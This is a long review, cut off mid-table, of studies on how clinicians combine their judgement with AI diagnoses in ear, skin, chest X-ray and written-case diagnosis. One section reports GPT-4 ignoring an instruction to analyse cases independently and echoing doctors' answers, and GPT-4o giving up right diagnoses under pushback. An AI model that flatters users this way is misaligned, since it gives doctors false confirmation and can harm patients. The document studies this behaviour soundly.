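All three groups were right about equally often after accepting a correction, because the AI was nearly always right. Their accuracy differed much more when they rejected one. The professors and senior residents gained about as many right answers by rejecting the AI as they lost. The junior residents gained 8 and lost at least 35, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the doctors' accuracy and the AI's when they disagreed.

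The junior residents got several times as many readings wrong by rejecting good advice from the AI as by giving up their own right answers when it was wrong. They gave up about half of those right answers, but that amounted to fewer than ten readings. A junior resident who disagrees with an AI this accurate should probably ask a senior colleague before overruling it.

The professors' results are harder to interpret. Yi and colleagues noticed that some professors changed a correct "neither" to a disease in the second round, and suggest that even experts may be prone to automation bias. Their counts give little support to this. The professors changed 15 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but they accepted a wrong answer from the AI only twice when it contradicted them. So in at least 13 of the 15 cases, they did not switch to a wrong diagnosis from the AI, though something else in its output,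 such as a finding of inflammation, could still have misled them. Without these losses, the professors would have scored within about a point of the AI.

There were only three professors, so one unusual person could change the group's result. The statistical tests also ignore differences between individual doctors, so the p-value of 0.03 overstates the certainty of the senior residents' lead over the professors.

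### Explanations for melanoma diagnoses

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors sort good advice from bad more successfully when the AI gives its reasons. The study had 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Each clinician judged whether the skin lesions in a set of magnified photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. Each set had 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat.

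The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis with an explanation in the third. Dermatologists had taught the AI to recognise features that they use themselves, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. It diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two melanoma features. The explanation named the features, outlined their locations, and gave the strength of the evidence for each one.

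The clinicians' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI that gave no explanations. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain could be due to chance. Explanations more clearly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12%, and their trust in the AI, by 18%. They also made the clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, though this increase could also be due to chance.

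The explanations showed whether the AI had found strong evidence for any feature, which could have helped clinicians judge when to doubt it. But the clinicians trusted it equally whether it had or not. (The endoscopists who treated a wavering diagnosis as a sign of doubt made better use of this kind of clue.) Their trust did depend on whether the AI agreed with them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust at 7.6 when its diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it did not. Such trust is not much help in a disagreement, because it is low whether or not the AI is right.

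A later study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points over plain AI. Eye tracking suggested that disagreements took more mental effort. Experience seems to affect any benefit from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified lesions tended to gain more from explanations, though the correlation was weak. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate group with plain AI and lost the most when explanations were added. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a newer study whose lead author, Orson Xu, draws a similar lesson: "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

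### Which errors to count

This study prompted the exchange that named the eight outcomes. It had reported only overall accuracy, and critics objected that this hid the errors that matter. Wies and colleagues replied with counts for all eight outcomes. Rosenbacke (2025) reprints the critique in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*. The errors in the table come from the comparison of the first and third phases, which covers 1,508 readings by 109 clinicians.

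| Error | Readings | Share of all readings | Share of chances to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician kept a wrong answer (true conflict) | 160 | 10.6% | 45% of 359 |
| Both wrong, answer stood (false confirmation) | 131 | 8.7% | 87% of 150 |
| AI wrong, clinician gave up a right answer (false conflict) | 64 | 4.2% | 44% of 146 |
| Both right, clinician switched to a wrong answer (true confirmation) | 58 | 3.8% | 7% of 853 |

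(The text of the reply gives the last share as 3.9%.) By the same counts, the clinicians alone were right in 66.2% of readings, the AI in 80.4% and the team in 72.6%, so this is another Conflict team. Both r and s were about 0.56.

The critics were right that overall accuracy leaves out a lot. They did not have the full data, so they estimated the rate of false confirmation by assuming that the clinicians' and the AI's errors were independent, and their figure of 6.6% was too low. False confirmation was also the hardest error to correct. Clinicians corrected only 19 of the 150 cases in which they and the AI had both been wrong.

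Among the 20 weakest clinicians, there were 104 readings in which only the AI was right, and half of them still ended in an error. The critics were therefore wrong to write that AI had helped to "stamp out" true conflict errors in this group. The AI did help these clinicians a good deal, but they adopted its right answers no more readily than the others did.

The two sides agree that the 15 best clinicians got worse with AI. They were right 87.3% of the time alone, 77.1% with plain AI and 81.5% with AI that gave explanations. The critics suggest that the AI led them to abandon right answers. With explanations, this happened in 12 readings, but these clinicians also adopted 7 right answers from the AI, a net loss of 5. They had a further net loss of 7 in cases where the AI's answer had matched theirs, so disagreements with the AI accounted for less than half of the decline with explanations.

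Part of the decline is probably due to chance. The critics chose these clinicians because they had scored at least as well as the AI in the first phase, on about 14 images each. With so few images, luck alone can easily move a score by ten points, so a group chosen for high scores would probably do worse the next time even without AI. For the same reason, the weakest quarter would probably improve without AI, so their rise from 50% to 66% is not all due to the AI.

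True confirmation errors, in which doctors abandon a correct answer that matches the AI's, were nearly as common as false conflict errors and should be counted too. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused them. I doubt this because the AI in the ear study gave no explanations, yet doctors still abandoned about 4% of the correct answers that matched the AI's. Ordinary inconsistency between readings could also account for much of the 7% in the melanoma study. To find out, researchers would need a group that reads the images twice without AI.

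Counting all eight outcomes is becoming more common, and Prelaj and colleagues did so in their lung cancer study, but even a full count is a poor measure of harm. In the melanoma study, clinicians could answer "mole, leave in", "mole, remove" or "melanoma", but the analysis combined the two mole answers. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole therefore counted as the same error whether the clinician wanted to remove it or leave it in, although removal would have cut out the tumour and leaving it in would have been far more dangerous.

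### Telling good corrections from bad

The two studies had almost the same number of disagreements, but the ear doctors handled theirs much better.

| | Ear images | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 499 | 505 |
| AI right in the disagreement | about 89% | 71% |
| Right AI answers adopted (s) | about 85% | 55% |
| Clinician's own right answers kept (r) | 68–72% | 56% |
| Right after accepting the AI's answer | 96% | 76% |
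| Right after rejecting the AI's answer | 32% | 34% |

One possible reason is that a doctor can often check a correction about an ear by looking again. If the AI reports a hole in the eardrum, she can look for it. But a melanoma can look so much like a harmless mole that a second look doesn't distinguish them. In an older survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists who had been wrong likewise adopted only 46% of the AI's right answers.

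Accepting a good correction was easier than resisting a bad one for the ear doctors, but about equally hard for the dermatologists. Good corrections far outnumbered bad ones in both studies, so a doctor who could not tell them apart would have done better to accept them all. Rejecting corrections helps only if the doctor can identify the few bad ones without rejecting many good ones, and only about a third of rejections in each study led to a right answer.

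This gets harder as AI improves. If the ear program had made half as many errors and the doctors had caught the same share of them, they could have rejected only about 4% of its good corrections before doing worse than the program did. They would also have had fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

ReachMD reports on a study in *JAMA Dermatology* that compared 652 physicians with three AI systems on 1,117 cases meant to resemble everyday practice, including rare and unusual ones. Dermatologists with more than ten years of experience were more accurate than all three systems. Such doctors would have more reason to reject the AI's corrections than the doctors in Seoul had. It is mostly unknown outside experiments whether they would reject the right ones, since only one of the 11 studies in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026) measured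 dermatologists' accuracy with AI's help.

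## Chest X-rays: radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The ear doctors and dermatologists had to choose one diagnosis, so they either accepted the AI's correction or rejected it. A clinician who gives a probability can also move it partway towards the AI's answer. In a large experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists adjusted their estimates towards those of an AI program that was more accurate than most of them, but on average their accuracy did not improve.

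### The experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was to be present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone.

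The experiment had three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, with no patient read twice |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then again with it |

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital provided the reference answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks too white) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

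Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the AI using the AUC, which is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's scored 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. But their average distance from the answer key, about 23 percentage points with the X-ray alone, did not shrink. Clinical history reduced that distance by 4%. Each reading also took about 4% longer with the AI.

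This is the Conflict scenario because most radiologists were less accurate than the AI, and seeing its predictions did not make them as accurate as the AI. The result is worse than in the four Conflict teams among the seven studies, which improved on the unaided clinicians.

### How much weight the AI got

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability with the one she should have reached from her own reading and the AI's. They used designs 2 and 3, in which the same person read the same patient with and without AI, and this equation:

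$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is in a patient with the finding than in a patient without it. A reader who combines the two sources correctly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, and in automation bias, b is larger than d. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

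Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 50% probability, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely in a patient without the finding as in one with it. She should lower her probability to 10%. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, she lowers it only to 36%.

If the finding is indeed absent, she is still better off at 36% than at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any reader who weighs her own reading correctly and whose only fault is giving the AI too little weight. Whenever the AI changes her decision, she makes the decision a perfect reader would have made. Giving the AI too little weight therefore wastes good advice, but that alone cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse.

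In the model that best fits the data, radiologists make a second error by treating the AI's reading as independent of their own. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%. If its prediction is based only on the same shadow, it gives her no new information, and she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she would go up to 51% at full weight. At a weight of 0.26 she would go up to 35%, which is still too high even though she has given the AI too little weight.

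The radiologists did something similar when the AI's prediction was uncertain. For predictions between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although correctly combining the AI's prediction with their own assessment would have lowered them.

### When the AI helped and when it did harm

Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction was in the middle range. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own also improved with the AI, while those who had been confident on their own that a finding was absent got worse. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and reports that errors were 10 percentage points lower when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident.

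The figures for the harm use a slightly different grouping. Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored its overlap with their own reading. The changes are in percentage points of distance from the answer key, so a negative number is an improvement.

| How the AI's evidence would look | Share of readings | Actual change with AI | Change if combined correctly |
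|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it really is | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |
| All readings (weighted average) | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 |

The radiologists gained a good deal in a quarter of the readings and lost a little in the rest, so the net effect was almost zero. A perfect reader would have gained in all three groups.

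The radiologists probably lost less than 7.7 points by misusing the AI. Their probabilities averaged 23%, but by the answer key only about 15% of the findings were present. The perfect reader also corrects this overestimation, which has nothing to do with the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' own readings for it, the estimates became 0.60 for b and 0.64 for d, so the AI got nearly as much weight as the radiologist's own reading. This version of the model fits the data less well, but it makes the evidence for automation neglect look weaker. Even with the adjustment, there was no average benefit.

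How the AI compares with the radiologists also depends on whose judgment counts as correct. The five experts judged 19% of the patients to be abnormal overall, while the participants' consensus was 51%, so the two groups clearly used different thresholds. If the participants' consensus replaces the experts' opinion for the two main findings, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. By that standard, the radiologists had less reason to follow the AI, although seeing its predictions still did not help them.

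### Neglect and automation bias

Distrust does not seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Before they started, they saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Offering some of the participants a $120 bonus for accurate answers made no clear difference.

Radiologists who neglect the AI miss out on its right answers, while those with automation bias accept its wrong ones, so the two faults need opposite remedies. Warning radiologists not to trust the software too much might protect patients from automation bias, but would probably make neglect worse. In this experiment, telling them to trust it more would not have been a good remedy either, because they would also have shifted their assessments further toward the AI's when its prediction was uncertain or only reflected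 what they had already seen.

### Which radiologists gained

If a hospital could tell in advance which radiologists would benefit from AI, it could give the predictions only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them, using data on 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings. Individual radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect of AI ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

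Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Skill did not reliably predict it either when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more when the researchers measured both on the same patients, but this was a statistical artifact, like part of the improvement among the weakest dermatologists in the melanoma study. The AI's accuracy was a better predictor, because radiologists gained more when its predictions were close to the truth and did worse when they were not.

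Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reached a somewhat different result with all 227 radiologists. Yu and colleagues had left out design 3 and 52 people from design 1. According to Martin, their code excludes participants who saw the AI's prediction in a separate step instead of alongside the X-ray. Martin counted each probability above 50% as a "yes", and by this measure accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. (These percentages flatter everyone, because most of the findings are rare. On 13 of the 15, a reader who always answered "absent" would be right about 96% of the time.)

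Martin also measured calibration, meaning here how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. Among equally calibrated ones, the less accurate gained more, by about 0.7 points. But neither link was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study, and the calibration link also disappeared under another common measure of calibration. A hospital could not yet use either link to decide who should see the AI's predictions, though it makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would make better use of advice.

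### Giving AI and radiologists separate tasks

If radiologists cannot combine their own reading with the AI's well, a hospital could assign each patient to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should check for airspace opacity, assuming a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI alone should decide for almost all patients. If missing one is very costly, radiologists should be involved for about half of patients, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Only a few patients should have a radiologist who sees the prediction, though the number would be much higher if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

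Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol turned this idea into a general proposal in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. That is almost the definition of the Conflict scenario. The editorial describes three ways to divide the work:

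- AI first: the software prepares the case, for example by summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- Doctor first: the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the software handles some patients alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

A hospital could switch between these models, perhaps using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test the models before hospitals rely on them. In the later talk, Rajpurkar proposed a more specific version of case allocation, in which the AI reads the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This fits the experiment's results well, but it depends on clinicians knowing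 when they should be unsure.

The experiment supports only case allocation, and that support comes from a calculation based on past readings. It did not test software that summarizes records or drafts reports, and Agarwal and colleagues say that their results may not apply to generative AI. These tasks may also raise the problem of trust again, because a radiologist may rely on the AI without knowing it. For example, a white patch on an X-ray suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. If the software leaves the cough out of its summary, the radiologist may reach the wrong diagnosis.

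The larger objection to case allocation is that it gives up the second reading. For patients the AI handles alone, the adoption rate s is 1 but the retention rate r is 0, because no radiologist is there to catch its mistakes. For patients the radiologist handles alone, s is 0 and r is 1. The team can still beat both partners if each gets the patients it is better at, but it loses every right answer that only the other partner would have given. Swedish breast screening avoided part of this loss by having a radiologist read every mammogram. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at the whole image. If the AI correctly rules out airspace opacity and nobody else reads the X-ray, other abnormalities may be missed.

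A hospital could use both readings without asking radiologists to weigh the AI's advice. The radiologist would read each image without the AI, and a formula would combine the two readings, as in the study of written cases. The AUC of 0.88 comes from a formula of this kind. But a radiologist would have to read every image, so the hospital would lose the time savings that make case allocation attractive.

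Rajpurkar helped develop CheXpert and co-wrote the papers on both the experiment and individual differences, so support for role separation would be more convincing from researchers outside this group. It may be too early to give up on joint reading, because the radiologists in the experiment had little time to learn when the AI was reliable.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted almost all. Without knowing how many of the rejected clots were real, we cannot tell whether the radiologists had overcome automation neglect or begun to develop automation bias.

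## Language models as first or second opinion

Doctors using a language model have sometimes gained little from it even when it was more accurate than they were, as happened with the radiologists who saw CheXpert's predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

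Some of the same researchers suspected that the problem was how the doctors and the model worked together. They set up a version of GPT-4 for joint diagnosis and tested whether it should give its opinion before or after the doctor's (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

### A shared table of diagnoses

Doctors in the first-opinion group pasted the case into the system and read the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. Those in the second-opinion group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or the medical website UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept their answers.

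The model gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, such as tests, although the doctors had to give only three of each. It could then combine both sets of answers in a table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, with short comments on the evidence for and against. The second-opinion group saw this table straight away, and the first-opinion group could ask for it. (In 10% of second-opinion cases, the model left it out.)

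Doctors could also argue with the model. When one disputed its statement that the patient had a fever, the model agreed that 99.6 °F was too low to count as one.

### Scores for each order

Of the 70 doctors, 39 were residents and 31 were fully qualified, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from, giving up to 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps and up to 15 for the list of diagnoses and the evidence.

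| | Doctors | Answers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI second | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| The same 43 doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI alone | – | 30 | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. The first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1 to 16) on the 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. That group never answered without the AI, so nobody can check whether its doctors were better to begin with.

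In the second-opinion group, scores on those 4 points rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point.

Neither group beat the AI alone, so both count as Conflict, although they came much closer to the AI's performance than the doctors in the 2024 trial did. Everett and colleagues credit the new design and may be right, but the trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4 for comparison. Prior experience is another possible explanation, since only 8% of these doctors had never used generative AI, whereas 32% of those in the earlier trial were first-time users. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, which may have helped as much as the table did.

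### The model's answers moved towards the doctor's

The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but Everett and colleagues suspected from the transcripts that it was not doing so. For a sample of 29 sets of answers from the second-opinion group, they checked whether all three of a doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the model's "independent" list. All three did in 48% of cases when the model had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% when it had analysed the same patient without them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

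That is about 14 cases compared with 1. When the model listed everything a doctor had thought of, it was usually because she had told it. A doctor who sees her own ideas in a supposedly separate analysis will probably feel more confident in them, even though listing a diagnosis is not the same as endorsing it. If she is wrong, she may get false confirmation that she would not have gotten from an independent model.

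The sample covered only two of the six cases, but *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. The study ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of 67 sets of answers that doctors had written in the trial. The share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

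Another experiment used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test what happens when the doctor has missed the diagnosis. When GPT-4o was given a case along with a list of possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one, it included the correct diagnosis about 30 percentage points less often than when it was given the case alone.

A doctor can avoid this by writing down her answer and pasting only the case into the model. The model then finishes its own list before it receives hers. Some doctors in the second-opinion group pasted in only the case, which counted as a failure to follow the trial's instructions. Yet this is the only version in which the doctor and the model answer independently, as they did in the study that pooled doctors' and models' diagnoses.

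### Management decisions with a chatbot

Decisions about a patient's care can be harder to score than diagnoses. Suppose a scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. The lump may well be cancer, but the choice between an immediate biopsy, a later one and a repeat scan depends on whether the patient is likely to come back, how they feel about invasive procedures and how long they are likely to live.

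*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, tested decisions of this kind. Of its 92 doctors, 46 could use both GPT-4 and ordinary references, and the other 46 had only the references. Each doctor had an hour to work through five cases, in which new information appeared in stages. Doctors in the GPT-4 group could consult it whenever they liked, so the trial did not compare using it as a first opinion with using it as a second.

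The doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues explain in an earlier report on the trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), that a panel of five experts per case gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Even a good doctor would miss many of these answers, so a low score doesn't mean poor performance.

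The doctors with GPT-4 beat those without it but only matched GPT-4 alone, which is augmentation without synergy. A doctor who copied the chatbot's answers would have scored about the same as one who thought about them. The doctors could also have matched GPT-4 without simply copying it, for example by gaining five points for adding things it missed and losing five for leaving out its good suggestions.

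The comparison is also imprecise, because it rests on only 25 chatbot answers, five for each case. The doctors using GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 9 points worse than GPT-4 alone to 7 points better, so some synergy is possible.

The scoring probably favoured the chatbot and the doctors who used it. Graders gave points for good answers but took none away for bad ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Potential harm, rated separately, was almost the same with and without GPT-4, with severe harm possible from 7.7% and 7.5% of answers respectively. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

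Written cases may also hide a doctor's main advantage. In a clinic, she might know that the man with the lump in his lung has missed his last three appointments, while the chatbot has only what someone has typed.

### Certified software that saved time

ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with European approval for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease. The doctors first answered without help, and then half used Prof. Valmed while the other half used their normal sources.

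According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among doctors using AI software and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those without it. Doctors using the software averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those without it.

Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, exactly as often as the doctors who used it. In the management trial, doctors improved by matching the AI because GPT-4 appeared to be better than a doctor with ordinary references. Prof. Valmed was no better than such a doctor, so matching it only saved time. This could still be useful in a busy clinic, provided the doctor does not become overconfident. Doctors using the software reported an average confidence of 57% in their diagnoses, far above their accuracy, but the control group was overconfident too.

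With only three cases, a program that always solved one and never solved the other two would score exactly 33.3%, and a different set of cases might have given quite different results. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had the opposite result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found synergy, because students with a language model did better than both students without one and the model alone. The students with the model also took much longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for those without it.

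Some of the 7-point second-opinion gain in the trial by Everett and colleagues may not have come from the AI, because the trial compared doctors' final answers with their own first ones. In ALLIANCE, the rheumatology control group improved by nearly 12 points on its second attempt without any AI. A second attempt would probably have helped Everett's doctors less, since they had already used references for their first answers.

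### What the order changes

All four trials with qualified doctors fall under Conflict, whether the doctor or the AI went first. The scores are percentages. In the last three trials, the gap between the team and the AI is small enough to be due to chance.

| Arrangement | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 available throughout (2024) | 74 | 92 | 76 | No clear benefit |
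| Diagnosis, AI first | 75 | 87 | 85 | Augmentation |
| Diagnosis, AI second | 75 | 87 | 82 | Augmentation |
| Management, GPT-4 available throughout | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | Augmentation |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed second | 35.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Time saved |

The order still affects what each partner contributes. A doctor who reads the AI's analysis first may anchor on it, meaning that her later thinking stays close to the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and an AI that was more accurate than they were. Their diagnoses improved only slightly because they relied too much on the AI's wrong advice. The two orders took about the same time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, putting the AI first saved about a minute out of eleven, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was about a minute and a half when doctors who did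 not follow the instructions were excluded.

Anchoring on an AI that is usually right can still raise the average score, because it raises the adoption rate s in many cases and lowers the retention rate r in a few. This may be why the first-opinion group did better on final diagnoses and next steps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Alternatively, the first-opinion group may have received better advice, because the model did not have a doctor's answers to repeat. The trial cannot separate these two explanations.

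Answering before consulting a language model keeps a record of the doctor's own judgement, and many doctors seem to prefer it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically worked out their own ideas and then used a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

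*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. Their adoption rate s was 64% and their retention rate r was 65%. The doctors followed advice much more often when it had a supporting citation, with s at 77% instead of 34% and r at 35% instead of 92%. They were no better at judging cited advice, since the sum of s and r was lower with citations (1.12) than without them (1.26).

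One argument for having students answer before they consult AI is that it helps them learn. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* argues that they should form their own hypotheses first, but presents this as a proposal that still needs testing.

### Newer models are harder to sway

The models in these trials are old, and newer ones respond differently to a doctor's opinion. Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models, the newest from late 2025. When they removed the correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, GPT-5 lost about 10 points without extended reasoning, but only 2 to 4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

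They then had a simulated doctor disagree with each model, arguing for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen the right one. The results are the AI's versions of s and r.

| Model | Accepted a right correction | Kept its right answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 54% | 1.41 |
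| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 94% | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 12% | 93% | 1.05 |

GPT-4o gave in almost every time, so its agreement after an argument told the doctor nothing. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely gave up a right answer, but it also rejected about three in four good corrections. (The cases it still got wrong may have been those where the right diagnosis looked least likely, which would make it seem more stubborn.)

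For models that are easily swayed by a doctor's suggestions, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before sharing any ideas. For models that rarely change their answers, they suggest treating the output as a separate second opinion and not trying to change it. A doctor can also tell the model that she is not confident in her reasoning. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three newer models and found that it restored the correct diagnoses that a misleading list had displaced, without losing the benefit of a good list.

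A model that rarely changes its answer is less likely to echo a doctor's mistake, so its agreement is stronger evidence that she is right. But if she is right and the model is wrong, discussion probably won't resolve the disagreement, and she will have to overrule it. Lopez and colleagues did not test how real doctors respond to these newer models. If the first-opinion group did better only because GPT-4 echoed the doctors in the second-opinion group, newer models should narrow the gap between the groups. If it did better because doctors follow advice more readily before making up their minds, the gap should remain, and so should the risk that they will follow bad advice just as readily.

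## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong AI advice

A good AI system makes too few mistakes for a short experiment to show how clinicians respond to them, so researchers add errors to its advice or make up the advice themselves. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they had training in AI or could see evidence that the advice was wrong.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

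Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use their usual references. Half the physicians had access to the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

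*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited results from an electrical test of her muscles. The case mentioned no such test, so a physician who checked the advice against it could have noticed that the results were made up.

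Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The gaps are in percentage points.

| | Real advice | Errors in three cases | Simple gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
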